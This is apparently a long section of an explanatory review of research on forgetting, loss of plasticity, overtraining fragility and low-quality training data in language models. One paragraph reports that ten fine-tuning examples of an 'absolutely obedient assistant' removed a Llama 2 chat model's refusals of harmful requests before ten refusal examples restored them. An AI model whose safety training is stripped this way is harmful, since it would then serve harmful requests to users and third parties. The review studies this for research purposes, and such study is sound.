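In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) used a test that rules out relearning of the facts in question. They trained a model from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people and then taught it to answer questions about them. Next, they trained it to answer questions about 20,000 new people, and within 150 steps its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

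Zheng and colleagues then took checkpoints from the last stage, retrained each one for a single pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on that other half was nearly 100% for checkpoints from the first 150 steps, and still 96% for the checkpoint from the end of the stage, at step 62,500. The two halves covered different facts, and one person's invented birthday couldn't be worked out from another's, so the retraining must have restored access to facts that were still in the weights. The missing 4% may be a real loss, but it is small compared with the fall in the original score.

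A tiny model shows why the untrained half matters. Suppose the model's answer to each fact is g × s, where g is a weight shared by all the facts and s is a weight for that fact alone. The right answer is 1 for every fact. An answer of 0.1 can come from a low g or a low s. The table shows the effect of one training step that uses only fact 1, with a learning rate of 0.5 and half the squared error as the loss.

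| | Access lost (g = 0.1, s = 1) | Facts erased (g = 1, s = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to both facts before the step | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Answer to fact 1 after the step | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Answer to fact 2 after the step | 0.55 | 0.10 |

Fact 1 recovers equally fast in both cases, so only fact 2 can be used to identify the cause, because it recovers only if the shared weight was the problem.

The experiment is the best evidence that a model's score can fall sharply while its knowledge stays almost intact. But it involved simple facts that the model had studied for 80,000 training steps, so it does not show that more complex skills survive equally well. The size of the new tasks also mattered, as there was little forgetting of any kind when each covered only 20 people.

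### How fast an ability returns

Psychologists have used relearning speed as a test of memory since 1885, when Hermann Ebbinghaus measured how much less work it took him to relearn a list of syllables than to learn it the first time. The same measure works for a network:

savings = 1 − (steps to relearn ÷ steps to learn from nothing)

If a fresh network needs 1,000 steps to learn a task and a model that forgot the task needs 100, the savings are 90%. But the model that forgot the task may relearn it quickly because it already knows the language and the format of the questions, rather than because it remembers the task. A better comparison is a model with the same pre-training and later training that never learned the old task. If that model needs 150 steps, memory of the task could account for savings of only 33%.

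Zheng and colleagues report that a Llama 2 chat model lost its ability to refuse harmful requests and then recovered it very quickly. The model at first refused every harmful request in a test, for a safety score of 100%. Training on ten examples that presented it as an absolutely obedient assistant lowered the score to 0%. Training on ten different examples, in which it refused harmful requests, brought the score back to about 99%.

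Ten examples seem unlikely to replace the original safety training, so some of it probably survived. But refusing is a simple behaviour, and a model without safety training might also learn it from ten examples. The score also counts only responses to harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get 100%. Researchers could find out how much the surviving training contributed by giving the same ten examples to a model that had never learned to refuse, and testing both models on harmless requests too.

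Slow or incomplete relearning is also ambiguous. Models trained on junk text recover only partly after further training on clean data, which could mean that the junk erased some of what they had learned. But a network that has lost plasticity learns everything slowly, including things it partly remembers. Researchers could separate the two explanations by measuring how quickly the same network learns a new task of similar difficulty.

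### Sampling from earlier checkpoints

A developer who has saved checkpoints can test whether an earlier one solves problems that the final model gets wrong. For *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) saved eight checkpoints while training Qwen models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The share of all questions that some checkpoint answered correctly but the last one got wrong ranged from 6.4% to 56.1%, depending on the model, the training method and the test.

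Guessing could explain much of the highest figure, which comes from GPQA, a test with four options per question. If eight checkpoints all guessed at random, at least one would be right on 90% of questions (1 − 0.75⁸) and the last would be right on 25%. The difference, 65% of questions, would count as forgotten even though no checkpoint had known any of the answers. The real model's figures were 81.4% and 25.3%. On MATH-500, where lucky guesses are rare because the model must write its own answer, between 6.4% and 29.8% of questions counted as forgotten. Li and colleagues always took each model's most probable output, which removes random variation between attempts, but small changes in the weights can still flip an answer when two outputs are almost equally probable.

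Li and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, taking 64 attempts at each problem either from the final checkpoint alone or from all eight checkpoints, eight from each. They measured pass@64, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved. Spreading the attempts across checkpoints raised pass@64 by more than 19 percentage points on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, by 13 on another competition and by 4 on the 2025 AIME. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so 19 points is about six problems.

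The method helps when checkpoints differ in which problems they can solve. If an earlier checkpoint solves a problem in 20% of attempts and the others never solve it, eight attempts from that checkpoint have an 83% chance of at least one success, while 64 attempts from the final checkpoint all fail. If all checkpoints had the same chance of solving any given problem, spreading the attempts across them would make no difference.

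These results suggest that the earlier abilities were real and that a developer can recover them from saved weights. They do not show that the final model still has those abilities, because the recovered solutions come from different weights. To find out whether the final model has lost the skill or only access to it, researchers would have to test that model itself, with new prompts or brief retraining.

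### When a repair fails

The strongest evidence for real loss is the work on output embeddings described earlier. Han and colleagues trained models on Korean and traced much of the forgetting to tokens that are rare in Korean text. In the embedding rows for tokens that never appeared in that text, most of the change lay along one shared direction. They subtracted different fractions of this shared change after training, but even the best fraction recovered only 0.7%, 2.5% and 4.6% of the forgetting in three models. Removing all of it undid between 8% and 134% of the models' gains in Korean, so at least one model ended up worse at Korean than before the training.

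Completely restoring the original rows was no better. In a run that included a little replay, it increased forgetting by 12% early in training and 69% at the end.

The models may still have retained their English despite these failures. Han and colleagues found that the rest of the change in the same rows had partly compensated for the shared drift. When they removed this compensation and kept the drift, forgetting grew by a factor of 1.6 to 2.4. Restoring whole rows discards the compensation along with the drift, so it is a poor repair even if most of the old ability survives elsewhere in the network.

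A less selective repair, in which Han and colleagues moved all of a Qwen model's weights part of the way back to their original values, worked much better. Moving them 5% of the way reversed 11% of the forgetting and undid 1% of the new learning, while moving them halfway reversed 81% and undid 30%. But this repair brings back old weights, so, like sampling from earlier checkpoints, it cannot show what the trained model still contained. Han and colleagues did not test whether new prompts or a little retraining on English would have restored the old performance.

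Two differences from the experiment on invented people suggest that the damage was different. First, Han and colleagues measured the loss on ordinary passages of text. A long English passage makes it fairly clear which language should come next, so the model is less likely to mistake the task. Second, freezing the layers nearest the input had different effects. It raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to as much as 44% in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, but made forgetting slightly worse when Han and colleagues tried it on a Qwen model learning Korean.

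### What the difference means for users and developers

Whether a skill is erased or only out of reach makes little difference to a user. Rewording the question may help if the skill is only out of reach, but a user who doesn't know the right answer may not notice that anything is wrong.

How much work a developer must do to restore a lost ability depends on whether it is erased or only out of reach. If the model has only lost access to a skill, a different prompt may be enough, or a short round of training on a sample of old questions, as in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. Erased facts have to be taught again one by one, and each may need hundreds of exposures, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's capacity experiments.

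The developer's other option is to go back to an earlier checkpoint, but that loses what the model has learned since. Keeping several checkpoints in use avoids this loss but requires more storage, which Li and colleagues reduced by training LoRA adapters and saving only those. Sampling from several checkpoints also produces many answers when the user wants one. Taking the most common of 64 answers gives the user a single answer, and accuracy on each of the three competition tests was still at least 7 points higher with eight checkpoints than with the final one alone.

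## Experiments on long training and the ability to keep learning

Researchers can tell loss of plasticity from forgetting by taking a previously trained network and a fresh one and training both on the same new task. If the fresh network reaches 88% accuracy and the previously trained one stops at 77%, the latter has lost plasticity, even if its accuracy on earlier tasks is intact. If it also reached 88%, it would have kept its plasticity despite forgetting every earlier task.

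Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, trace the first evidence to psychologists in the early 2000s, who found that small networks learned examples added late in training less well than the original examples, even after the same number of passes. Ash and Adams later showed that a network trained first on part of a dataset could end up performing much worse than one trained on the whole dataset from the start.

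### Two thousand image tasks

The landmark demonstration is *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). It used photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. In each task, a network learned to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. It went through 1,200 training pictures 250 times, was tested on 200 others and then moved on to a new pair. The 1,000 kinds of object give about half a million pairs, so the experiment never ran out of new tasks.

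Dohare and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. They tested the system on each task right after training it on that task, so forgetting earlier tasks could not lower the score. Later tasks were also no harder on average than early ones.

After 2,000 tasks, the deep network's extra layers gave it almost no advantage over a linear network, which has no intermediate layers and only adds up weighted pixel values. The linear network started afresh on every task, because the researchers reset the output layer each time and it has no other layer. The learning rate affected when the deep network's decline began. The highest of three rates worked best on the first two tasks but ended up doing worse than the linear network, while at lower rates performance improved somewhat before it fell.

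In another experiment, closer to the way a product grows, Dohare and colleagues trained an 18-layer network to recognise 5 kinds of object, then 10, and so on up to 100, while still training it on the old kinds. At each stage, they compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same kinds. The earlier training helped at first but did harm beyond 40 kinds. At 100 kinds, the network's accuracy was 5% lower than that of the one trained from scratch. A developer who makes few updates may therefore see only the benefit of earlier training.

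### A simulated robot that stopped walking

In the image experiments, the network got worse at learning new tasks. Dohare and colleagues also found a system that got worse at the one task it was practising. They used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to teach a simulated ant-like robot to walk forwards. Developers also use PPO to train language models on people's preferences.

When the friction of the floor changed every 2 million time steps, the robot did well until the first change, then did worse and worse. With constant friction, its reward rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the robot failed in every attempt. Researchers usually stop such experiments after 3 million steps, which would have hidden the collapse.

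Even though the friction stayed constant, the robot's training data changed, because changing how it walked also changed the situations it learned from. Dohare and colleagues attribute the collapse to both forgetting and loss of plasticity. The robot's reward fell, so it must have forgotten a good way of walking. It never found a good way again, so it must also have lost some ability to learn.

Part of the robot's decline came from Adam, the training algorithm, which divides an average of recent gradients by their typical size, the square root of an average of their squares. With the usual settings, the newest gradient counts for 10% of the first average, but its square counts for only 0.1% of the second. If a large gradient G follows a long run of tiny ones, the average gradient becomes about 0.1G and the typical size about √0.001 × G, or 0.032G, so the step is about three times the learning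 rate. Setting both shares to 1% reduces the step to about a tenth of the learning rate. This change made the decline less severe but did not prevent it.

### What changes inside the network

Only the network's weights changed between the first task and the 2,000th, so the cause of the decline in learning must lie in the weights. Dohare and colleagues looked for this cause in networks that learned to recognize handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled in a new way for each of 800 tasks.

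As scores fell, more and more units stopped responding. Each unit in these networks adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not. For example, a large update might change a unit's sum from 0.5x + 0.1 to −0.3x − 0.1, which is negative for every input between 0 and 1. A slight change to the weights would still give an output of zero, so the gradient is zero, and training doesn't change the unit unless earlier layers change its inputs. At one learning rate, up to a quarter of the units had stopped responding after 800 tasks. With the Adam optimizer, the share levelled off at about 60%.

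The weights also grew, which can slow learning by changing the curvature of the loss. Near a minimum, each gradient step multiplies the remaining distance in a given direction by:

1 − learning rate × curvature

If the curvature in the steepest direction is 100, any learning rate above 0.02 makes the distance to the minimum in that direction grow. At a safe rate of 0.01, the distance in a gentle direction with a curvature of 1 shrinks by 1% per step and halves in 69 steps. If larger weights raise the steepest curvature to 1,000, the learning rate has to be ten times lower, and halving the distance in the gentle direction takes about 690 steps. Dohare and colleagues offer this as a possible link between large weights and slow learning.

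Finally, the units became more alike. Dohare and colleagues measured this with the effective rank, which estimates how many independent patterns a layer's activity contains:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

Here pₖ is the share of activity in pattern k. Four equally strong patterns give an effective rank of 4. If one pattern has 97% and three others have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2. A network in that state may do well on its current task but has few distinct features to use when it starts the next one.

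These changes do not explain every case of plasticity loss. Dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training, made the loss worse but left all three measures about the same.

In *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) tested whether such measures can predict how well a network will learn. They saved many checkpoints of small networks, trained each one on a new task and recorded how much its loss fell. They then checked how often a measure correctly predicted which of two checkpoints would learn better. Guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the results for a single training step.

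| Measure | Number-prediction task that changes slowly | Scrambled digits |
|---|---|---|
| Share of active units | 67.1% | 34.6% |
| Effective rank | 69.8% | 85.8% |
| Number of directions with substantial curvature | 73.4% | 82.1% |
| Optimisation readiness | 98.7% | 90.6% |

On the digits, the checkpoint with more active units usually learned less well. Effective rank was a better predictor of learning ability, but Wang and colleagues proved that it can fail completely. A network can have many varied features, none of which helps with the distinction that the new task requires. Gradient descent then makes no progress, even though the effective rank is close to its maximum.

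Their own measure, optimisation readiness, multiplies the strength of the gradient on the new task by its consistency across examples. It predicts better than the measures of features and units, partly because it uses the new task's correct answers, which those measures leave out. A developer therefore cannot calculate it before the task comes up. Dead units and low diversity remain useful warning signs, but a network without them may still have lost plasticity.

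### Resetting little-used units

If a fresh network learns well because its weights are small and random, renewing a few of them all the time might keep an old network plastic. Dohare and colleagues call their version of this idea continual backpropagation. Alongside ordinary gradient steps, the program keeps a running average of each unit's usefulness:

usefulness = size of the unit's output × total size of its outgoing weights

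A unit scores low if its output is close to zero or if the next layer hardly uses it. From time to time, the program gives the least useful unit in a layer new random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights to zero so that the new unit does not disturb the network's answers. Zero outgoing weights also give the unit a usefulness score of zero, so the program protects it from another reset for a set number of updates. In the network that learned 100 kinds of object, the program reset one unit about every 200 updates in a layer of 512.

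On the ImageNet pairs, continual backpropagation showed no decline over 5,000 tasks. Its final accuracy was only slightly better than a fresh network's, but on the 5,000th task it needed about 10 passes through the pictures, versus about 125 for the fresh network. Continual backpropagation also removed the handicap in the experiment with 100 kinds. The robot on the constant floor kept improving throughout 50 million steps when the researchers combined the method with a mild penalty on large weights.

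The penalty alone was enough for the ImageNet pairs. For the robot, it had to be so strong that the robot learned only a mediocre way of walking. Another method, Shrink and Perturb, shrinks all the weights a little and adds random noise to them. It worked almost as well on the scrambled digits, but too much noise made the loss of plasticity worse and too little had no effect.

Continual backpropagation does not prevent forgetting, because it measures each unit's usefulness on current data and may reset a unit that an old task still needs. Developers usually avoid loss of plasticity more simply, by discarding the old network and training a new one on the old and new data together. But for a large language model, this can cost millions of dollars each time.

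### Whether language models lose plasticity

The same cost kept Dohare and colleagues from studying large language models. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained eight smaller GPT-type models with between 5 million and 314 million parameters, not counting the embeddings that represent tokens. Each model trained on 5 billion tokens of English, then the same amount of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, and then began again with fresh English text.

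After each round of eight languages, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and then discarded the copy, so Vietnamese stayed new to the model throughout. They scored each copy by the area under its Vietnamese loss curve during this training. A lower score meant faster learning.

Training on other languages helped at first. The 314-million-parameter model's score improved by more than 1.5% from its score after the first round, and the 53-million-parameter model's by 0.5%. But after some point, more training made every model slower to learn Vietnamese. That point came after the first round for the two smallest models and after the seventh for one with 83 million parameters.

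Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a formula to the turning points, in which T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks and P the number of parameters:

T = 0.000013 × P^0.83

Doubling a model's size therefore delays the turning point by a factor of about 1.8. The predictions in the table were calculated with the unrounded exponent, 0.8269.

| Parameters | Predicted turning point, in tokens | Tokens per parameter |
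|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 23 billion | 4,500 |
| 106 million | 280 billion | 2,700 |
| 314 million | 690 billion | 2,200 |
| 1 billion (extrapolated) | 1.8 trillion | 1,800 |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 9 trillion | 1,300 |

Larger models can train for longer before they reach the turning point, but they reach it at fewer tokens per parameter. This matters most for small models trained for a very long time. In their work on capacity, Marek and colleagues noted that some developers use up to 60,000 tokens per parameter. That is far above any ratio in the table.

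The largest models in use are much bigger than any in the study. For a model with a trillion parameters, more than 3,000 times the size of the largest one tested, the formula puts the turning point at about 540 trillion tokens. If the true exponent were 0.1 lower, the turning point would come at less than half that many tokens. The fit is rough even within the tested range, where the 12-million- and 53-million-parameter models fall well off the line. The study is good evidence that small language models lose plasticity and that size delays the loss, but weak evidence about when a frontier model would be affected.

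The comparison is also with the model's own earlier learning speed, not with that of a fresh network. A model just past its turning point learns more slowly than it did at its best but may still learn Vietnamese faster than a fresh network would. The 27-million-parameter model became slower than it had been after its first round only after 320 billion tokens.

The abrupt switches between languages, which ordinary pre-training avoids, seem to have hastened the loss of learning ability without being necessary for it. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also trained their three smallest models on a fixed mixture of all eight languages, and these models passed a turning point too. After 475 billion tokens, the 27-million-parameter model became slower than at its first test.

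Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues looked for a cause inside the models, but the results were inconclusive. In the 106-million-parameter model, the average size of the weights fell for twelve rounds while its ability to learn Vietnamese got worse. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in one layer became nearly inactive. But the 12-million-parameter model lost more plasticity than either, and its share of inactive units did not rise after the fifth round. Some attention heads, the components that select which earlier tokens to use, came to concentrate on very few tokens or to spread almost evenly over all of them, but this did not consistently match the decline either. A remedy that targets only one of these symptoms may therefore fail in a language model. They did not test continual backpropagation or any other remedy.

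### Longer pre-training can make a model fragile

A model pre-trained for longer can still learn new material well but lose more of its old abilities in the process. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that this loss can be large enough to make the fine-tuned model worse than one pre-trained for less time. They call this catastrophic overtraining.

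Springer and colleagues' main example is OLMo-1B, a language model with 1 billion parameters whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its pre-training. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after the checkpoints were fine-tuned to follow instructions, the one trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on a test of following instructions than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on tests of reasoning and knowledge. It did about as well as a checkpoint trained on only 1.5 trillion.

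When the researchers instead trained the checkpoints to answer questions about images, the later ones learned the new skill better, but their scores on the text tests fell more. These later checkpoints were more fragile but had not lost plasticity. In the instruction experiment, the later checkpoint showed both fragility and a loss of plasticity, because it also did worse on the skill it was being taught.

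Models with 7 billion parameters showed no such effect after training on up to 3 trillion tokens. But that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for the smaller model, so larger models may reach the problem later. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues point out that their formula fits both results, since it puts the turning point at 1.8 trillion tokens for the smaller model and 9 trillion for the larger ones. Springer and colleagues mention that Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Checking whether it became harder to fine-tune would be a useful test of the formula, although the two studies measured different things.

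### Progressive sensitivity

To find the mechanism, Springer and colleagues pre-trained their own small models, with 15 million to 90 million parameters, on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens. They then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pre-training, which the researchers call progressive sensitivity. At first, the improvement from more pre-training outweighed the extra damage, so the loss after adding noise fell. Later the damage grew faster than the improvement, and the loss rose. With more noise, the loss started rising earlier in pre-training.

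Their analysis of a simple linear network explains why this can happen. The network learns features one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength s lowers the loss by s², but noise in the weights now distorts that feature too, at a cost proportional to s. The loss after noise therefore changes by:

change = c × s − s²

The constant c depends on the amount of noise and the width of the network. A strong feature does more good than harm, but one with a strength below c does not. Suppose c is 1 and the features have strengths of 3, 2 and 0.5. The table leaves out a small amount of damage from noise, which is the same in every row.

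| Features learned | Loss without noise | Loss after noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.25 | 13.25 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 7.25 |
| 3 and 2 | 0.25 | 5.25 |
| 3, 2 and 0.5 | 0 | 5.5 |

Learning the last feature completes the original model but makes the disturbed one worse. Someone who looked only at the loss without noise would have no reason to stop training before the model learned that feature.

Fine-tuning moves the weights in a particular direction rather than at random, but it produced the same pattern. At a fixed learning rate, longer pre-training led to more damage. A lower rate reduced the damage, but the model often learned less of the new task. Springer and colleagues therefore also chose the best learning rate for each model and task. In the models with 30 million parameters, longer pre-training still eventually raised the loss on general text for four of six tasks. For two of the six,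 it raised the loss on the new task as well.

### Learning-rate decay and sharpness

Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pre-training, so the later OLMo-1B checkpoints differed from the earlier ones in learning rate as well as training length. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that the lower learning rate causes the effect.

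Their argument starts from the limit on stable steps described above. With learning rate η, training becomes unstable in any direction whose curvature exceeds 2/η. The highest curvature, called sharpness, tends to rise during training until it reaches about this limit, where the instability pushes it back. A learning rate of 0.01 holds sharpness to about 200. If the rate drops to 0.001, sharpness can rise to 2,000. The training loss rises more steeply around a sharper model, so a fine-tuning step of the same length increases that loss more.

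Rofin and colleagues tested this on models whose developers had held the learning rate constant for most of pre-training and lowered it only at the end. They estimated sharpness by adding noise to the weights and measuring the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. In SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 billion), sharpness stayed flat while the rate was constant and then rose steeply. In SmolLM3, the damage from fine-tuning jumped at the same point. If the number of tokens alone had caused the damage, it should have grown steadily. But the researchers observed existing models instead of changing the schedule themselves, and they say they cannot strictly claim a causal link.

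Sharpness also rises when developers lower the learning rate gradually. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, estimated sharpness by finding the smallest step that makes the loss go up. In OLMo-2 7B, sharpness dropped early, then rose through 4 trillion tokens of pre-training and the shorter stage that followed, as the learning rate fell. The researchers did not test whether the later checkpoints were worse after fine-tuning.

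Learning-rate decay probably isn't the whole explanation. In Springer and colleagues' controlled experiments, the learning rate fell to zero by the end of every run, yet longer runs still produced more fragile models. The findings may still be compatible, because a longer run with the same shape of schedule also spends more steps at low learning rates. Decay cannot explain the slower learning of Vietnamese, because Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after a brief warm-up. Fragility after pre-training and loss of plasticity may therefore have different causes, even though both appear after long training.

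The learning rate during fine-tuning has the opposite effect. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 1 billion parameters at several rates. At the same training loss, the models trained at lower rates had kept more of their general abilities. In measurements along individual steps, doubling a step roughly doubled the change in the model's internal features but less than doubled the improvement on the new task. This suggests that many small steps can reach the same loss with less change to the features. The comparison used loss on the training examples, so it does not show which rate gives the best results on new examples.

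### Flatter pre-training

If sharpness makes a model fragile, pre-training that avoids sharp regions should make it sturdier. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, start from the curvature term in the earlier interference formula. At the end of pre-training, the gradient of the old loss is small, so:

increase in old loss ≈ ½ × distance² × curvature in the direction of fine-tuning

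The formula predicts that if fine-tuning moves the weights a distance of 0.1, the old loss rises by 0.05 when the curvature is 10 and by 0.5 when it is 100. In the experiments, it usually overestimated the damage, especially after long pre-training, so it works better as a rough upper limit than as a forecast.

Watts and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) to keep the curvature low. At each step, the program moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss. It then calculates the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights. These updates favour regions where the loss stays low even if the weights shift.

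The researchers trained models with 60 million parameters on 192 billion tokens, with and without SAM, then fine-tuned them on code. At the same loss on code, the loss on general text had risen by 0.5 in the ordinary models and by 0.1 in those trained with SAM. Models trained with SAM also forgot less than ordinary models that had reached the same pre-training loss. This suggests that the gap did not arise only because models trained with SAM learn more slowly and so finish pre-training at an earlier, less fragile stage.

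Changing the learning rate had a similar effect without SAM. A higher peak rate and a shorter period of decay both reduced forgetting, even when they made the pre-trained model slightly worse. The pre-trained model did best when the rate was lowered over the last 20% of training, but the fine-tuned model did best with 5%, the shortest period tested. A developer who chooses the schedule by testing only the pre-trained model will therefore tend to choose one that makes it more fragile.

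SAM roughly doubles the computation needed for each step, so Watts and colleagues also tried using it only at the end of training. They took a version of OLMo-2 with 1 billion parameters that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on 50 billion more, with either SAM or the usual method. Before fine-tuning, the SAM version scored 42.9 on a set of general tests and the other scored 43.2. The SAM version lost 31% less of its general ability than the other after fine-tuning on mathematics problems, and 35% less after training on instructions. It also lost 40% less when the researchers compressed the weights to 4 bits each, which developers do to make models cheaper to run. SAM gave no such benefit after fine-tuning on texts about music, and they do not know why. They did not test whether flatter pre-training protects a model during reinforcement learning.

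## Experiments with low-quality and machine-generated data

A model can also decline because of what its training data contain. People often confuse three kinds of harmful data, which do damage in different ways. Suppose a developer keeps training a medical assistant. Correct text about football is irrelevant data. It teaches the model nothing false about medicine, but it uses up training steps and may interfere with medical knowledge. Medical advice full of mistakes is low-quality data, and the model learns to reproduce the mistakes. The assistant's own earlier answers are machine-generated data. Even if each answer is correct, the set may leave out rare diseases, so the next version never learns about them.

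Narrow data alone may do little harm. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) trained a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters for 1,000 steps on a single category of questions from a larger instruction dataset. At a normal learning rate, the loss on the whole dataset rose by only 0.06. The same paper trained the model repeatedly on just eight examples to damage it. In Allen-Zhu and Li's capacity experiments, varied junk data mainly slowed the learning of useful facts.

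The harm from poor data depends on how the mistakes are distributed. If 20% of the answers to every yes-or-no question are wrong at random, a well-trained model assigns the right answer a probability of about 80%, so it is still correct whenever it picks the more probable option. If the mistakes all concern one drug, the model learns the wrong answer about that drug. Mistaken feedback from users can do the same kind of harm.

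### The "Brain Rot" experiment

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested whether trivial social-media posts make language models worse. They drew two sets of 1.22 million tokens each from a million public Twitter posts. The junk set had posts with fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total. The control set had posts with more than 100 tokens and none of these reactions.

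The researchers continued pre-training four models on mixtures of the two sets, with three passes through the data. They then fine-tuned every model on 5,000 instruction-following examples, because the extra pre-training had damaged that ability. The base model in their comparisons received the same fine-tuning but was not trained on any posts.

The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. ARC-Challenge has multiple-choice school science questions, which the model had to answer by reasoning step by step. In the long-context tests, from the RULER benchmark, the model had to find and combine information in about 4,000 tokens of text. In one of these tests, it had to identify the most common words in the text.

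| Training posts | ARC-Challenge with reasoning | Common words | All long-context tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.2 | 91.8 | 93.9 |
| 0% junk (control) | 72.1 | 83.7 | 89.7 |
| 20% junk | 71.2 | 83.3 | 89.7 |
| 50% junk | 69.3 | 61.8 | 80.0 |
| 80% junk | 64.1 | 62.7 | 79.0 |
| 100% junk | 57.2 | 52.3 | 71.0 |

These figures come from the revised paper. The first version, *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, gave slightly higher control scores of 74.9 for reasoning and 84.4 for common words.

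The model trained only on junk posts scored 14.9 points lower in reasoning and 31.4 points lower on the common-words test than the model trained on control posts. But the control model also scored below the base model, by 5.1 and 8.1 points. Those drops are about a quarter of the junk model's total fall in reasoning and a fifth of its fall on the common-words test. With 20% junk, the model did almost as well as with none.

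### Junk posts compared with ordinary text

The choice of control matters a great deal. In the revised paper, Xing and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B on the same amount of two other kinds of text: randomly chosen posts and C4, a cleaned collection of ordinary web pages.

| Training data | ARC-Challenge with reasoning | All long-context tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.2 | 93.9 |
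| Long, unpopular posts (control) | 72.1 | 89.7 |
| Ordinary web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 |
| Short, popular posts (junk) | 57.2 | 71.0 |

Training on ordinary web pages lowered the reasoning score by 10.6 points, compared with 20 points for junk. The harm specific to junk is therefore 9.4 points when measured against web pages, rather than 14.9 when measured against the control posts. On the long-context test, web pages lowered the score by only 3.6 points, while random posts lowered it by 17.5 and junk by 22.9. Most of the long-context loss with junk therefore came from training on Twitter posts in general, about half of which have no more than 30 tokens.

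Xing and colleagues also tested popularity and length separately. Selecting posts by popularity alone produced a gap between junk and control of 16.6 points in reasoning and 13.7 on the long-context tests. Selecting by length alone produced gaps of 10.0 and 16.9. The number of likes cannot affect a model trained only on the text, so popular posts must differ in what they contain. The junk posts were angrier and more negative on average, but the researchers did not test whether this caused the decline. Repetition is an unlikely cause, since the junk set contained fewer duplicates than the control set.

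A second definition of junk had weaker effects. Xing and colleagues had GPT-4o mini sort posts by the quality of their content, and its labels agreed with people's judgements 76% of the time. Training only on this kind of junk lowered the reasoning score from 76.6 to 67.7. Replacing a fifth of the junk with better posts raised the score to 77.6.

The learning rate mattered more than the quality of the posts. At ten times the usual rate, the model scored 40.3 on the long-context tests after training on control posts alone, compared with 71.0 after training on junk posts alone at the usual rate. At a tenth of the usual rate, it scored 87.6 after junk posts alone and 91.9 after control posts, but it also learned much less from the posts.

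### Skipped reasoning and partial recovery

After training on junk, the model often answered without reasoning first. GPT-4o mini sorted the model's 501 wrong answers on ARC-Challenge by type of failure, and 74.8% of them contained no reasoning. For a model trained on posts selected only for being short, 29.8% of 402 wrong answers contained none. Short posts rarely explain how their authors reached a conclusion, so the model may have been imitating their style.

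The scores without step-by-step reasoning support this explanation. On ARC-Challenge, the model trained on junk data scored 4.6 points below the control when it answered directly, but 14.9 points below when it wrote out its reasoning. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from how the model reasons rather than what it knows about science.

Xing and colleagues tried to restore the model's reasoning by having it criticise and revise its own answers. The model then skipped fewer steps but made more errors. When GPT-4o mini wrote the criticism instead, the rate of skipped reasoning fell to about the base model's level after six rounds, and accuracy largely recovered. But GPT-4o mini also pointed out factual and logical errors, so this test cannot show that the weaker model could still reason correctly on its own.

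Retraining reversed only part of the decline. The researchers increased the instruction tuning from 5,000 examples to 50,000, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. The best retrained models still scored 17.3 points below the base model in reasoning, compared with 20.0 in the main experiment, and 9 points below it on the long-context tests, compared with 22.9. Further pre-training on web pages or control posts helped less than instruction tuning.

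Xing and colleagues conclude that the damage is deeply internalised. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because training the base model on web pages and control posts also lowered its reasoning score. A better test would be to give the control model the same retraining and check whether it recovers further than the junk model.

### How far the result extends

Llama 3 8B declined more in reasoning than any other model in the study. On the long-context tests, only the smallest model declined as much as Llama 3 8B.

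| Model | Reasoning: base | Control | Junk | Long context: base | Control | Junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 43.3 | 38.1 | 31.4 | 76.8 | 67.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 89.9 | 90.3 | 86.4 | 95.0 | 94.1 | 93.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.1 | 88.0 | 83.5 | 93.3 | 92.9 | 88.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 |

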